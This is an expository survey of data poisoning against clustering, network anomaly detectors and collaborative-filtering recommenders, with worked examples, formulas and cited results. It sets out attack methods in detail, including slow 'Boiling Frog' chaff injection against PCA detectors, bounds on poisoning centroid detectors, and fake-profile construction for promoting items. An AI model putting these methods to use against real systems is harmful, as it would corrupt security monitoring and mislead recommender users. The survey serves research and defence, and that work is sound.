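# Data poisoning of clustering and recommender systems: bias, corruption, errors and missing data

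## Learning without labels and the ways its data can go wrong

Data poisoning means changing, adding or withholding the data that a computer system learns from, so that the system learns what an attacker wants. Much of the research concerns classifiers, which learn from examples that someone has labelled with the right answer, such as emails marked as spam or not spam. Clustering and recommender systems mostly learn without such labels, from records that nobody has marked true or false. A clustering program sorts records, such as samples of malicious software or measurements of network traffic, into groups of similar ones. A recommender system uses records of what people rated, bought or watched to suggest what each of them might want next.

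The data used for clustering and recommendation can contain faults even when no one is attacking it. Sensors fail, shoppers buy presents for other people, and viewers seldom rate films they didn't want to see. An attacker can produce the same kinds of fault on purpose, and it can be hard to tell from the data alone whether a fault was deliberate.

### What clustering computes

*Data clustering* (Dinh, Hauchi and colleagues, 2024) defines a cluster as a group of objects more closely related to one another than to the objects in other groups. To measure how closely two records are related, a program usually turns each one into a list of numbers. A malware sample, for example, might become a list of counts of the network requests it makes. Each list is a point in space, and similar records lie near each other.

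The best-known method is k-means. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, K, and the method looks for the division of the points that keeps them closest to the centres of their own clusters. Lederman, Silva-Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *The Catastrophic Failure of the k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions*, write the objective in its standard form:

$$\min_{S_1,\dots,S_K}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \sum_{i\in S_k}\lVert x_i-\mu_k\rVert^2$$

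Here $x_i$ is the i-th data point, $S_k$ is the set of points in cluster k, $\mu_k$ is the average of those points (the centroid), and the double bars stand for straight-line distance. Finding the best division is NP-hard and impractical for large datasets, so most programs use Lloyd's algorithm. It assigns every point to the nearest centroid, recomputes each centroid as the average of the points now assigned to it, and repeats until no point changes cluster. The total never rises between rounds, but the algorithm can still settle on a mediocre division if the starting centroids are poorly placed.

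Other clustering methods form groups differently. Hierarchical clustering usually starts with each point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. Density-based clustering treats crowded regions as clusters and points in sparse regions as noise. Data-stream clustering updates its groups as records arrive and discards old records from a moving window. In all of these methods, a point's group depends on where the other points lie, so one person's record can change how someone else's is grouped.

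### What collaborative filtering computes

Collaborative filtering recommends items to a user based on the behaviour of users with similar histories. It works on the user-item matrix, a table with one row per user and one column per item. Most of the table is empty because users typically rate only a small fraction of a large catalogue. The system estimates the missing ratings and shows each user the items with the highest estimates.

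The older way of doing this goes through neighbours, meaning users with similar tastes. Nikolakopoulos, Ning and colleagues (2021), in *Trust your neighbors*, give the prediction as a weighted average:

$$\hat r_{ui}=\frac{\sum_{v\in N_i(u)} w_{uv}\,r_{vi}}{\sum_{v\in N_i(u)}|w_{uv}|}$$

The predicted rating of user u for item i is $\hat r_{ui}$. The set $N_i(u)$ holds the users most similar to u who have rated item i. Neighbour v gave the item the rating $r_{vi}$, and the weight $w_{uv}$ measures how similar u and v are, often by the correlation between their ratings of items both have rated. In the survey's example, Eric has not seen *Titanic*. Lucy, whose taste is close to Eric's (weight 0.75), gave it five stars, and Diane (weight 0.15) gave it three. Eric's predicted rating is (0.75 × 5 + 0.15 × 3) / 0.90, or about 4.67.

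Now suppose a stranger opens an account, copies Eric's known ratings closely enough to earn a weight of 0.9, and gives *Titanic* one star. The same formula then yields 2.83, although the stranger has used only the ordinary rating form. A fake profile is an account like this, whose recorded behaviour someone invented to influence the recommender.

Matrix factorisation takes another route to the blanks. It describes every user and every item by a short list of numbers, and multiplies the two lists together to predict a rating. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, speak of 20 to 100 such numbers, or factors. For films some of them may line up with recognisable qualities, such as comedy against drama, and others may mean nothing a person could name. Training looks for the lists that best reproduce the known ratings:

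$$\min_{p,\,q}\ \sum_{(u,i)\ \text{known}}\Big[\big(r_{ui}-q_i^{\top}p_u\big)^2+\lambda\big(\lVert q_i\rVert^2+\lVert p_u\rVert^2\big)\Big]$$

The vector $p_u$ describes user u, $q_i$ describes item i, and their product $q_i^{\top}p_u$ is the predicted rating, which training brings closer to the real rating $r_{ui}$. The constant λ sets a penalty on large values in the vectors, to keep the model from fitting the few ratings it has too closely. Practical systems also first subtract the overall average and how far each item and user tends to differ from it. If the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* runs 0.5 above average and Joe rates 0.3 below, then the baseline guess for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.9, and the vectors only have to account for the difference between that and his real rating.

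In the neighbour method, a false rating affects predictions for users who resemble the fake profile. In matrix factorisation it can affect every user, because it shifts the item's vector $q_i$, which is used in all predictions for that item.

Many services have few ratings, so they rely on implicit feedback, which is behaviour such as clicks, plays and purchases, read as a sign of preference. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky explain why this is weaker evidence than ratings. There is no negative feedback, since a viewer who skipped a programme may have disliked it or never heard of it. The positive feedback is also unreliable, because a shopper may have bought a book as a gift, and a viewer may have fallen asleep with the television on.

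Hu and colleagues address this by separating preference from confidence. Any recorded use counts as a "yes" and no use as a "no", and each carries a confidence weight of 1 + αr, where r is the amount of use and α is a constant that they set to 40. A programme watched once in full therefore weighs 41 times as much as one never watched. This suits honest viewers, whose repeated viewing indicates liking, but it also lets an automated account increase the weight of its records by replaying a programme. Hu and colleagues also offer a logarithmic version, in which each further repetition adds less weight.

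### Why missing labels matter for security

An operator can detect fairly directly that a classifier has learned from poisoned data, but needs examples with known answers to measure its accuracy. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), notes that attacks which degrade a whole model usually show up in standard measures such as accuracy. It also describes a defence that adds each new training record provisionally and discards it if accuracy falls.

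An analyst who clusters malware usually has no labelled examples. Dinh and colleagues divide measures of cluster quality into external ones, which compare the result with an outside reference, and internal ones, which use only the clustered data. Without labels, the analyst has only internal measures, which are calculated partly from the poisoned records. In *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013) describe a more basic problem. Without labels there is generally no "malicious" class, so the usual definition of a successful attack (a bad sample that passes for a good one) no longer makes sense. They instead define a successful attack as one that changes how chosen samples are grouped while leaving the other groups mostly unchanged.

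Recommenders fall between learning with labels and learning without them. An operator can hide some ratings, predict them from the rest and measure the error, as researchers routinely do. The hidden ratings then serve as labels, but nobody has verified them, and they come from the same accounts as the other ratings, including fake accounts. A scheme that promotes a single product will also barely change the average error over millions of ratings.

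Defences that work in labelled learning do not always work without labels. *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Mohus and Li, 2023) reviewed 86 papers and found that most types of unsupervised system have been attacked by poisoning, and that several established defences do not work on unsupervised systems. Its examples of failed defences come from models that generate data, so they are only indirect evidence about clustering.

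These systems often learn from data that outsiders supply. Security companies gather malware through honeypots, which are machines left exposed so that attackers will infect them, and through public services that accept files from anyone. Recommenders also depend on data from the public. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Recommender Systems*, count this openness among the main obstacles to securing them, because the operator cannot know in advance how much data will arrive or what it should look like. Users' tastes also change with seasons and fashions, so a filter that removes unusual accounts will remove some real users. Refusing data from the public would protect the system but leave it with little to learn from.

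### Four faults

Fields use the terms bias, corruption, error and missing value differently, but it helps to distinguish them. Bias is a consistent difference between the data as a whole and what they are supposed to represent, even if each record is genuine. Corruption means that some records do not belong in the dataset because they come from a source other than the one the system is meant to learn from. An error is a wrong value in a record that does belong. A missing value is one that the dataset should contain but doesn't.

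| Fault | Clustering, by accident | Clustering, on purpose | Recommendation, by accident | Recommendation, on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Honeypots sit in a few networks and catch mostly the attacks common there | An attacker floods the honeypots with one family of malware | An advertising campaign inflates a film's ratings | A seller pays real customers for five-star ratings |
| Corruption | A faulty export mixes in records from another system | An attacker adds bridge points between two clusters so that the algorithm merges them | A web crawler's page visits enter the click log | An attacker registers fake profiles |
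| Errors | A sensor misreads a value | A malware author alters a sample's measured features so that it lands in another group | A shopper buys a gift, and the log shows a preference | An attacker plants false browsing history in a real person's account |
| Missing values | A network link fails and an hour of traffic is lost | An attacker holds back the samples that would reveal a group | People do not rate films they never chose to watch | A group of users agree to stop rating |

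These categories overlap. A paid rating from a real customer could count as an error if one looks at the single record, or as bias if one looks at the pattern. Nguyen and colleagues classify the planted browsing history as profile pollution rather than poisoning proper. It usually requires a trick that makes the victim's browser send requests in the victim's name, which is hard to repeat on a large scale.

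### Three kinds of missing value

The effect of a missing value depends on why it is missing, and statisticians distinguish three cases. Values are missing completely at random when the chance that they are missing is unrelated to the data, as when a server loses one record in twenty regardless of content. The confusingly named "missing at random" means that the chance depends only on information the dataset does record. For example, if younger users rate films less often, but users of the same age are equally likely to rate a film whether or not they liked it, an analyst who knows the ages can correct for the gap. Values are missing not at random when the chance still depends on the missing value itself after accounting for everything recorded.

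Ratings generally belong to this last case. Breese, Heckerman and Kadie (2013), in *Empirical Analysis of Predictive Algorithms for Collaborative Filtering*, which first appeared in 1998, warned that people mostly vote on items they have accessed, and are more likely to access items they like. Suppose half of all users would give a film five stars and the other half would give it one, for a true average of 3. If half of those who would give it five stars rate it, but only a tenth of the others do, the recorded average is about 4.33. The probability that a given rating is observed, here 0.5 or 0.1, is called its propensity. Collecting a million more ratings in the same way would not correct the bias.

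Every recommender has to handle blanks, and each way of doing so makes an assumption about why they are blank. The matrix factorisation above trains on known ratings alone. Breese and colleagues try filling blanks with a neutral or slightly negative default vote, and Hu and colleagues count a blank as a "no" with low confidence. An attacker who withholds data exploits whichever assumption the operator has made. The withheld data will normally be missing not at random, since the attacker chooses what to withhold by its content.

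### Average-case noise and worst-case data

Independent mistakes tend to cancel. If random measurement noise with a typical size of 1 disturbs two groups of 50 points on a line, one around 0 and the other around 10, some points move left and others right, and each group's average ends up off by only about 0.14. Four times as many points would halve that error.

Suppose instead that the measurements are perfect and an attacker adds one record, at 1,000, with K set to 2. If the two real groups stay apart and the new point joins the nearer one, the sum of squared distances is about 961,000. If the new point gets its own cluster and the two real groups merge, the sum is 2,500. K-means favors the second division because its sum is much smaller, so a single record erases the distinction the analyst was looking for. Adding more honest data offers little protection, because the attacker can move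 the record further out. Robust statistics measures this kind of weakness by the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far.

A record at 1,000 is easy to spot and delete, and ratings must stay between one and five. These limits narrow the attacker's options, but the attacker still chooses among them deliberately. A hundred fake profiles all rate the same item in the same direction, whereas careless users scatter their mistaken ratings over the whole catalogue. Similarly, Biggio and colleagues argue that the theory of cluster stability available when they wrote cannot directly settle whether clustering is secure, because attackers design adversarial noise for the particular algorithm.

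Systematic faults such as selective rating lie between random noise and deliberate attacks. They do not cancel out, but nobody has designed them to do the most harm. A method that copes well with random noise may therefore fail against bias, and one that corrects a known bias may still fail against an attacker.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

A worst-case analysis has to limit the attacker, because an attacker who controls all the data can produce any result. Researchers set these limits by stating what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

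Security research classifies attackers' goals by the property they target. An attack on availability ruins the output as a whole, an attack on integrity changes only how chosen records are treated, and an attack on privacy extracts information about the people in the data. Nguyen and colleagues describe a commercial version of this scheme for recommenders. Promotion attacks make a target item appear more often, demotion attacks make it appear less often, and untargeted attacks make the recommendations bad overall. A seller has an obvious motive for promotion, and a competitor for demotion. The motive for ruining a whole service is less obvious, though a rival platform might have one.

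Biggio and colleagues classify an attacker's knowledge by whether it includes the data, how each record is turned into numbers, the algorithm and its settings. In a white-box attack the attacker knows all of this, in a black-box attack only what any outsider can observe, and in a grey-box attack something in between. Attackers can make up for some of what they don't know. A malware author can run honeypots too and collect similar samples, and someone attacking a recommender can build a surrogate model, which imitates the target system, and use it to prepare the attack. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical. They think white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions and are worth studying mainly to test a system against the worst adversary.

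Capability covers how many records the attacker can add or alter, and how freely. Malware must still work after it is disguised, so its author can't change it freely. A fake user who rates ten thousand films in a week will attract attention, so models of attacks on recommenders usually cap both the number of fake accounts and the number of ratings per account. Instead of adding ratings, some attackers visit two items together so that the system links them, or supply doctored product images.

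Biggio and colleagues combine the three parts into one optimisation problem. Of the sets of records the attacker can inject, the problem is to find the one that scores best on the attacker's goal, averaged over whatever the attacker is unsure of. For an attack meant to wreck a clustering, the score measures how much the grouping of the genuine points changes. In the simplest case, it counts the pairs of points that share a cluster before or after the attack, but not both.

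Poisoning changes the data a system learns from, whereas evasion leaves the learned model as it is and alters an input afterwards so that the model produces the wrong output. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the difference with an online marketplace. Tampering with one shopper's browsing history for a single session changes what that shopper sees during the session, while getting fraudulent reviews or purchase records into the training data changes what many shoppers see for as long as the records stay there. In a backdoor attack, the attacker does both, first poisoning the training data to plant a hidden response and later presenting the trigger that sets it off.

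The distinction between evasion and poisoning largely disappears in clustering. Biggio and colleagues observe that there is no separate test phase, because the points to be grouped are the same points that determine the groups. A malware author who disguises a sample so that it joins a harmless-looking cluster is trying to evade detection, but submitting the sample also changes the data from which the clusters form.

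## Outliers and slow drift in clustering and anomaly detection, 1997–2012

Statisticians studied bad data in clustering well before anyone treated it as an attack. They focused on outliers, records far from all the others, which might come from a broken sensor or a data entry error. In the late 1990s some of them built clustering methods that discard such records. About ten years later, security researchers took up similar ideas for detectors that keep learning from new data. An attacker can damage these detectors without sending an outlier.

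### How one point breaks k-means

A single distant record can make k-means merge two real groups, as the one at 1,000 did earlier. In a smaller example, six points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12 form two clusters with centres at 1 and 11 and a squared error of 4. If a seventh point is added at 100, the squared error is about 5,945 when the real groups are kept apart, but only 154 when they are merged.

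Lloyd's algorithm merges the two real groups even when it starts with the correct centres, 1 and 11. It puts the point at 100 in the upper cluster, which moves that centre to 33.25. The points at 10, 11 and 12 are now closer to the centre at 1, so they switch clusters in the next round. Any outlier beyond about 25 gives the merged grouping a lower total squared error than the correct one. Asking for three clusters recovers the real groups, but a second outlier at −100 makes them merge again.

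*Robust Bregman Clustering* (2018) states that a single adversarial point can drag the best set of centres arbitrarily far, whether the clustering uses squared distance or any other member of the family of distance measures called Bregman divergences. The breakdown point of k-means is therefore one record out of n, which shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. The average has the same weakness, while the median, the middle value of a sorted list, has a breakdown point of one half.

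### Trimmed k-means

Cuesta-Albertos, Gordaliza and Matrán (1997), in *Trimmed k-means*, proposed leaving out a fixed share of the data. The analyst chooses the number of clusters k and a trimming fraction α, and the method looks for the points to discard and the centres that together make the remaining error smallest:

$$\min_{R}\ \min_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k}\ \sum_{i\in R}\ \min_{j}\lVert x_i-\mu_j\rVert^2,\qquad |R|=\lceil n(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

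Here R is the set of points that are kept. Cuesta-Albertos and colleagues call this "impartial trimming", because the data determine which points are removed. In the example, impartial trimming removes a stray point at 6, halfway between the groups, which a rule that cut off the largest and smallest values would miss.

Programs usually search for the answer with a modified Lloyd's algorithm:

1. Pick k starting centres.
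2. Measure the distance from each point to its nearest centre.
3. Set aside the fraction α of points with the largest distances.
4. Recompute each centre from the points that remain in its cluster.
5. Repeat from step 2, with all the points back in play, until nothing changes.

If the procedure may discard one point and starts with centres at 1 and 11, it drops the point at 100 and returns the right clusters. It fails when the starting centres are 6 and 100, because the outlier is then at distance zero from a centre. The procedure discards a real point at 0 or 12 instead and stops there, with an error of 110.8 rather than 4. Programs therefore try many random starts and keep the result with the lowest error.

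Choosing α is harder. Suppose the dataset contains two bad records, both at 100, and the analyst asks for two clusters. The table gives the best solution for each number of discarded points.

| Points discarded | Cheapest solution | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Real groups merged; bad records form a cluster | 154 |
| 1 | One real point dropped, the rest merged; bad records form a cluster | 110.8 |
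| 2 | Bad records dropped; real groups intact | 4 |
| 3 | One whole real group dropped; bad records form a cluster | 2 |

Trimming too few records leaves some of the bad ones in, while trimming too many lets the method discard a genuine group and keep the bad records, which add little to the error because they are identical. An analyst who tried all four settings would see the error fall sharply at two discards and hardly improve afterwards, which suggests that two is the right number, although real data seldom show such a clear change.

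### TCLUST and the limits of trimming

Trimmed k-means looks for round clusters of equal spread. *A general trimming approach to robust Cluster Analysis* (2008) introduced its successor, TCLUST, which also finds stretched and tilted clusters of different sizes. Each cluster j has a weight $\pi_j$, a centre $\mu_j$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_j$, which describes how widely and in which directions its points scatter. TCLUST discards a fraction α of the points and chooses everything else to maximise

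$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \sum_{i\in R_j}\log\big(\pi_j\,\varphi(x_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\big)$$

where $R_j$ is the set of points kept in cluster j and φ is the density of the normal distribution, the multidimensional bell curve.

Without a further constraint, an attacker could exploit this score. Two identical records at 100 have no scatter, so a cluster fitted tightly around them has unlimited density, and the method would keep them and discard other records instead. TCLUST prevents this by capping the ratio between the largest and smallest scatter (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrices) across all clusters and directions. The analyst has to set that cap as well as k and α. *Choice of trimming proportion and number of clusters in robust clustering* (2023) explains that these settings interact because a handful of stray points may be outliers, a very small cluster, or part of a very scattered one.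 An analyst sorting malware can't tell from geometry alone whether such points are a sensor fault, a new malware family or records planted by an attacker.

*Extending TCLUST to higher dimensions* (2026) combines TCLUST with a method that looks for clusters near lower-dimensional subspaces. With 100 measurements per record, a single covariance matrix has 5,050 separate entries to estimate.

The breakdown point of an average or a median is a single number, but that of a trimmed clustering method also depends on the data. In the example, the method withstands two bad records at any distance when it trims two records, but not when it trims three, because one real group has only three records. *Robust k-means*, a theoretical analysis from 2016, found that two outliers are enough to break a related method that borrows from outlier detection in regression, although that method can still recover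 the clusters if the dataset is "well-structured". A security argument based on a breakdown point therefore has to assume how large and how well separated the genuine groups are, which is what someone clustering unlabelled malware is trying to find out.

A high breakdown point prevents fake records from moving an estimate arbitrarily far, but they can still move it by a limited amount. If 10 of 100 records are fake and all of them are high, the median moves from the middle of the genuine records to about their 56th percentile. This shift is small, and 10 fake records can't move the median much further. But some systems retrain on data that their earlier versions accepted, so a small shift in one round becomes the starting point for the next.

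### ANTIDOTE and the boiling frog

In effect, an anomaly detector fits a single cluster to normal data and raises an alarm at any point outside it. Normal behaviour changes, so operators retrain such detectors regularly.

One well-known detector of this kind monitored backbone networks for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. It used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of measurements varies most. On Abilene, the Internet2 backbone in the United States, each measurement consisted of the traffic volumes on 54 links over five minutes, and four directions captured most of the variation. The detector split each new measurement into a part along those four directions and a remainder, and raised an alarm if the squared length of the remainder exceeded a threshold.

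In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) simulated an attacker who spends the week before an attack sending junk traffic, or chaff, along its planned route. The chaff makes traffic on that route vary more. Since PCA chooses its directions by variance, they tilt towards the route, and less of the eventual attack falls outside those directions.

With clean training data, the detector missed 3.67% of the simulated attacks. One kind of attacker could see only the volume on the link where the chaff entered, and added the most chaff when that link was already busy. By raising average traffic on the affected links by 10%, this attacker increased the share of missed attacks to 28%. With a 20% increase, the detector did little better than guessing. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, raised the share to 38% with a 10% increase and to about 90% with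 a 30% increase. Rubinstein and colleagues regard that much knowledge as unrealistic and included this attacker to find the limits of the method. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), an earlier summary, reported 24% rather than 28% for a 10% increase, and noted that using more principal components gave no useful protection.

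A slower version of the attack spreads the poisoning over several retraining rounds. Rubinstein and colleagues call it Boiling Frog, after the folk tale about a frog that doesn't notice slowly warming water. The detector retrains every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing whatever it flagged as anomalous. In the first week the attacker adds a little chaff. Most of it gets through and makes the next model slightly more tolerant, so the attacker can add more in the second week.

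When traffic on the attacked links grew by 5% a week, the detector missed half of the attacks after three weeks. At 15% a week it missed more than 70%. The filter rejected only about 5% of the chaff each week under the slower schedules. It rejected much more under the 15% schedule at first, but after a month the rate had fallen to the same level because the model had learned from the chaff that got through. A one-week attack needed about 18% extra traffic to reach the same 50% miss rate. Growth of 5% a week compounds to about 16% over three weeks, so judging by these figures, the attacker gains mainly in stealth, since no single week shows a large jump.

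The multi-week results come from simulated traffic. Real Abilene traffic changed so much over six months that PCA didn't work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attacker. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that PCA should succeed on steady simulated traffic, so failure there is stronger evidence against it. That seems fair, but it leaves open how well a slow attack would work amid real fluctuations. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues had already shown in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* that the detector was hard to tune in practice, and ANTIDOTE notes their finding that ordinary routing outages can contaminate the detector's model of normal traffic.

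The robust replacement, also called ANTIDOTE, changes how the detector measures spread. It uses a search method called PCA-GRID to find directions with a large median absolute deviation (MAD) in place of a large variance:

$$\mathrm{MAD}(r_1,\dots,r_n)=1.486\times\operatorname{median}_i\,\big|\,r_i-\operatorname{median}_j(r_j)\,\big|$$

The constant makes the result agree with the standard deviation on normally distributed data. For the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the standard deviation is 1.58 and the MAD is 1.486. If the last value becomes 100, the standard deviation rises to about 45 and the MAD does not change. ANTIDOTE also centres the data on a multidimensional median and sets its alarm threshold by fitting a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values than the normal distribution does.

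Rubinstein and colleagues found that, without poisoning, the replacement made about as many mistakes of each kind as ordinary PCA. With poisoning, it discarded more of the chaff, missed fewer attacks, and protected nearly all of the 144 routes through the network. In one example with 35% poisoning by the fully informed attacker, the main direction found by ordinary PCA turned sharply towards the attacked route, while the one found by PCA-GRID moved noticeably less.

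The evidence for this protection is mostly experimental. The MAD has a breakdown point of one half, but an attacker who adds chaff whenever traffic is above its average may alter nearly half of the week's measurements, which is close to the limit of what the theorem covers.

### How much poison a slow attack needs

The attacker's effort can be calculated exactly for a simpler detector that stores the average c of its training points and accepts any new point within a fixed distance r of c. The detector then includes each accepted point in the average. To get a malicious point accepted when it lies farther than r from c, the attacker has to move c towards it.

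A poison point further than r from the centre is rejected and has no effect, so the attacker places each one at distance r, straight in the direction of the malicious point. If the average already covers m points, adding this one moves it by r/(m + 1). When the detector starts with n clean points and keeps everything for ever, i poison points move the centre by

$$\frac{r}{n+1}+\frac{r}{n+2}+\dots+\frac{r}{n+i}\ \le\ r\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{i}{n}\Big)$$

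The attacker needs at least $n(e^{D}-1)$ points to shift the centre by $D$ radii. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $D = 5$, that is about 147,000 points.

A detector that keeps every past point also adapts more and more slowly to genuine change, so practical detectors use a window of fixed size, in which each new point replaces an old one. If the replaced point lies, on average, at the current centre, each poison point moves the centre by r/n, regardless of how many came before. The same shift of five radii then takes about 5,000 points.

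Dropping the oldest point also helps the attacker, because that point lies behind the moving centre. Once poison fills the window of n points, they are spread evenly from the oldest, a distance r behind the centre, to the newest, r ahead of it. Replacing the oldest point with a new one therefore moves the centre by 2r/n.

These results match the proofs in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010), which credits earlier work by Nelson and Joseph for the logarithmic case. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) covers the subject at greater length. Kloft and Laskov also tried a seemingly safer rule, in which each new point replaces its nearest neighbour so that the window stays varied. In simulations with a window of 100 points and up to 100 dimensions, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of poison points.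 It moved faster in higher dimensions, and in the highest it moved faster than under the rule that removes a typical point.

Kloft and Laskov then tested the nearest-neighbour rule on real web traffic. They recorded ten days of requests to a server at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST and took malicious requests from 20 known exploits. They represented each request by its counts of three-byte sequences. A poison request must be a valid byte string as well as a point in the right place, so they approximated the ideal points by splicing together genuine requests. This approximation roughly halved the speed of the attack, but the attack still succeeded against a window of 250 requests after overwriting between 2% and 35% of them.

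The exploits lay close to normal traffic, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary. At such distances, keeping all past data adds little protection. With 1,000 clean points and a distance of 0.179 radii, the attacker needs about 180 points against a fixed window and about 196 against a detector that never discards old points. The large difference between 5,000 and 147,000 points appears only when the malicious point is far outside the boundary.

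### Limiting the attacker's share

So far every new point has been poison. On a working server, honest traffic keeps arriving and pulls the centre back. Suppose a fraction ν of new points comes from the attacker, and the centre has already moved a distance d. A poison point lies r ahead of the centre. An honest point lies, on average, at the original centre, d behind. In a window of n points, the expected movement per new point is

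$$\frac{1}{n}\big[\nu r-(1-\nu)\,d\,\big]$$

Progress stops when the bracket reaches zero, at

$$d=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\,r$$

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can expect to move the centre by at most 0.053 radii, and an attacker with half the traffic by at most one radius. Moving it by five radii would take five sixths of the traffic. A longer attack doesn't raise the limit. With a 5% share and a window of 1,000, the centre covers 95% of the possible distance within about 3,200 new points and then barely moves. Kloft and Laskov prove the same limit and show that random variation around it shrinks towards zero as the window grows. This is a much stronger guarantee than the logarithmic one, which only increases the number of points the attacker needs.

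The formula also gives the smallest share of traffic that an attacker needs to control, which ranged from 5.5% to 15.2% for the 20 exploits. Kloft and Laskov simulated the two extremes, using the rule that removes a typical point. The exploit furthest from normal traffic succeeded when the attacker had 16% of the traffic and failed at 14%, against a predicted 15.2%. The nearest exploit succeeded at 6% and failed at 4.5%, against a predicted 5.5%. Such a share might be impractical for most attackers on a busy site, but it could be a modest number of requests on a quiet one.

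The calculation assumes that the detector accepts all honest points. In practice, as the centre moves, some of them fall outside the circle. The detector rejects them, the pull back weakens, and the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to watch the false alarm rate and stop learning, or return to a safe earlier state, when it exceeds a cap α. The limit then becomes

$$\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}\,r$$

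In their tests, a cap of 0.5% did not interrupt normal operation. With that cap and 5% of the traffic, the attacker's limit rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii. To estimate the rate reliably, they suggest caching new data, for example for a day, before the detector learns from it.

This scheme requires the operator to know which alarms are false, but the traffic is unlabelled. If attacks are rare, the total alarm rate may be a good enough substitute. An attacker can also use the cap to switch learning off by sending junk that sets off alarms. Kloft and Laskov mention this as a separate type of attack but don't analyse it. Their proof also assumes that the average of honest traffic is fixed, although the usual reason for retraining is that it changes.

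Later work studied the poisoning of other detectors. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates how many poison samples an attacker would need against three common methods, including the density-based clustering algorithm DBSCAN, and checks the estimates on standard test datasets. Some security teams now run a separate program that warns when malware has drifted away from what their classifier learned. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examines attacks on these programs. They differ from malware classifiers in purpose and technique, but they also learn from data.

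## Fake rating profiles, 2002–2007

A few researchers began asking what a dishonest user could do to a recommender several years before Rubinstein and colleagues poisoned a simulated network detector. Until then, the field had mostly compared recommenders by how accurately they predicted ratings. In *Promoting Recommendations*, O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2002) argued that researchers should also judge robustness, the ability to make good predictions from noisy data, by imagining what malicious users might try.

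Robustness is hard to define for recommender systems because a changed recommendation doesn't prove that there was an attack. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2005) point out in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* that most information systems count as breached if an unknown user can change how they behave, but a recommender is meant to let unknown users do this.

O'Mahony and colleagues (2004) divided robustness into accuracy, which is how close predictions come to people's real opinions, and stability, which is how little predictions move when someone adds false ratings. An accurate system can still be unstable. If fake accounts raise the predicted rating of one film by two stars for everybody and leave the predictions for a thousand others unchanged, the system is still accurate on average, but its predictions for that film are not stable. False ratings can even make a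 system more accurate, for example by moving a prediction from three stars to four for a viewer who would have given four, but the system is still unstable because the prediction moved.

### The parts of a fake profile

Every fake profile gives the target item the highest possible rating in a promotion attack and the lowest in a demotion attack. *Attacks on collaborative recommender systems*, a set of textbook slides, notes that a profile with no other ratings is useless against a neighbour-based recommender. The recommender cannot compare it with other users' profiles, so it never becomes a neighbour. The attacker therefore adds ratings for filler items to make the profile look like an ordinary user's. Some attacks also include a few selected items that a particular audience is likely to have rated.

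Burke and colleagues give a small example with ratings from 0 to 1. Alice has rated four books, and an author called Eve wants the system to recommend a fifth to Alice. The rows below come from their table.

| User | Book 1 | Book 2 | Book 3 | Book 4 | Eve's book | Similarity to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | ? | |
| Real user A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.97 |
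| Real user B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | | 0.2 | 0.87 |
| Real user C | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Fake profile 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Fake profile 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.97 |

Suppose the system takes a weighted average over the three most similar users. Without the fakes, Alice's predicted rating for Eve's book is (0.97 × 0.0 + 0.87 × 0.2 + 0.33 × 0.2) / 2.17, or 0.11. The first fake profile pushes user C out of the top three and raises the prediction to 0.41. The second pushes out user B and raises it to 0.67. If the system used only the most similar user, one fake would raise the prediction from 0.0 to 1.0.

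Many neighbour-based recommenders also correct for how generously each user rates:

$$\hat r_{ui}=\bar r_u+\frac{\sum_{v} w_{uv}\,(r_{vi}-\bar r_v)}{\sum_{v}|w_{uv}|}$$

Here $\bar r_u$ and $\bar r_v$ are the two users' average ratings, and the other symbols are as before. The formula now uses the difference between each neighbour's rating of the item and that neighbour's average rating. This helps Alice very little. With one neighbour, her prediction rises from 0.16 to 0.92 after the attack.

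### What the attacker has to know

Fake profile 1 works so well because it copies Alice's ratings exactly, but outsiders can't normally see those ratings. O'Mahony and colleagues built some of their early attacks from copies of real profiles. Such attacks can prove that a system is vulnerable, but they are a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve in practice. In much of the later work, researchers looked for ways to get a similar effect with less information.

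| Attack | Selected items | Filler items | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Random ratings around the system's overall average | The overall average and spread |
| Average | None | Random ratings around each item's own average | The average rating of every filler item |
| Bandwagon | Best-sellers, with top ratings | Random ratings, as in the random attack | Which products are popular |
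| Favourite-item | One user's favourites, with top ratings | Lowest ratings | That user's tastes |
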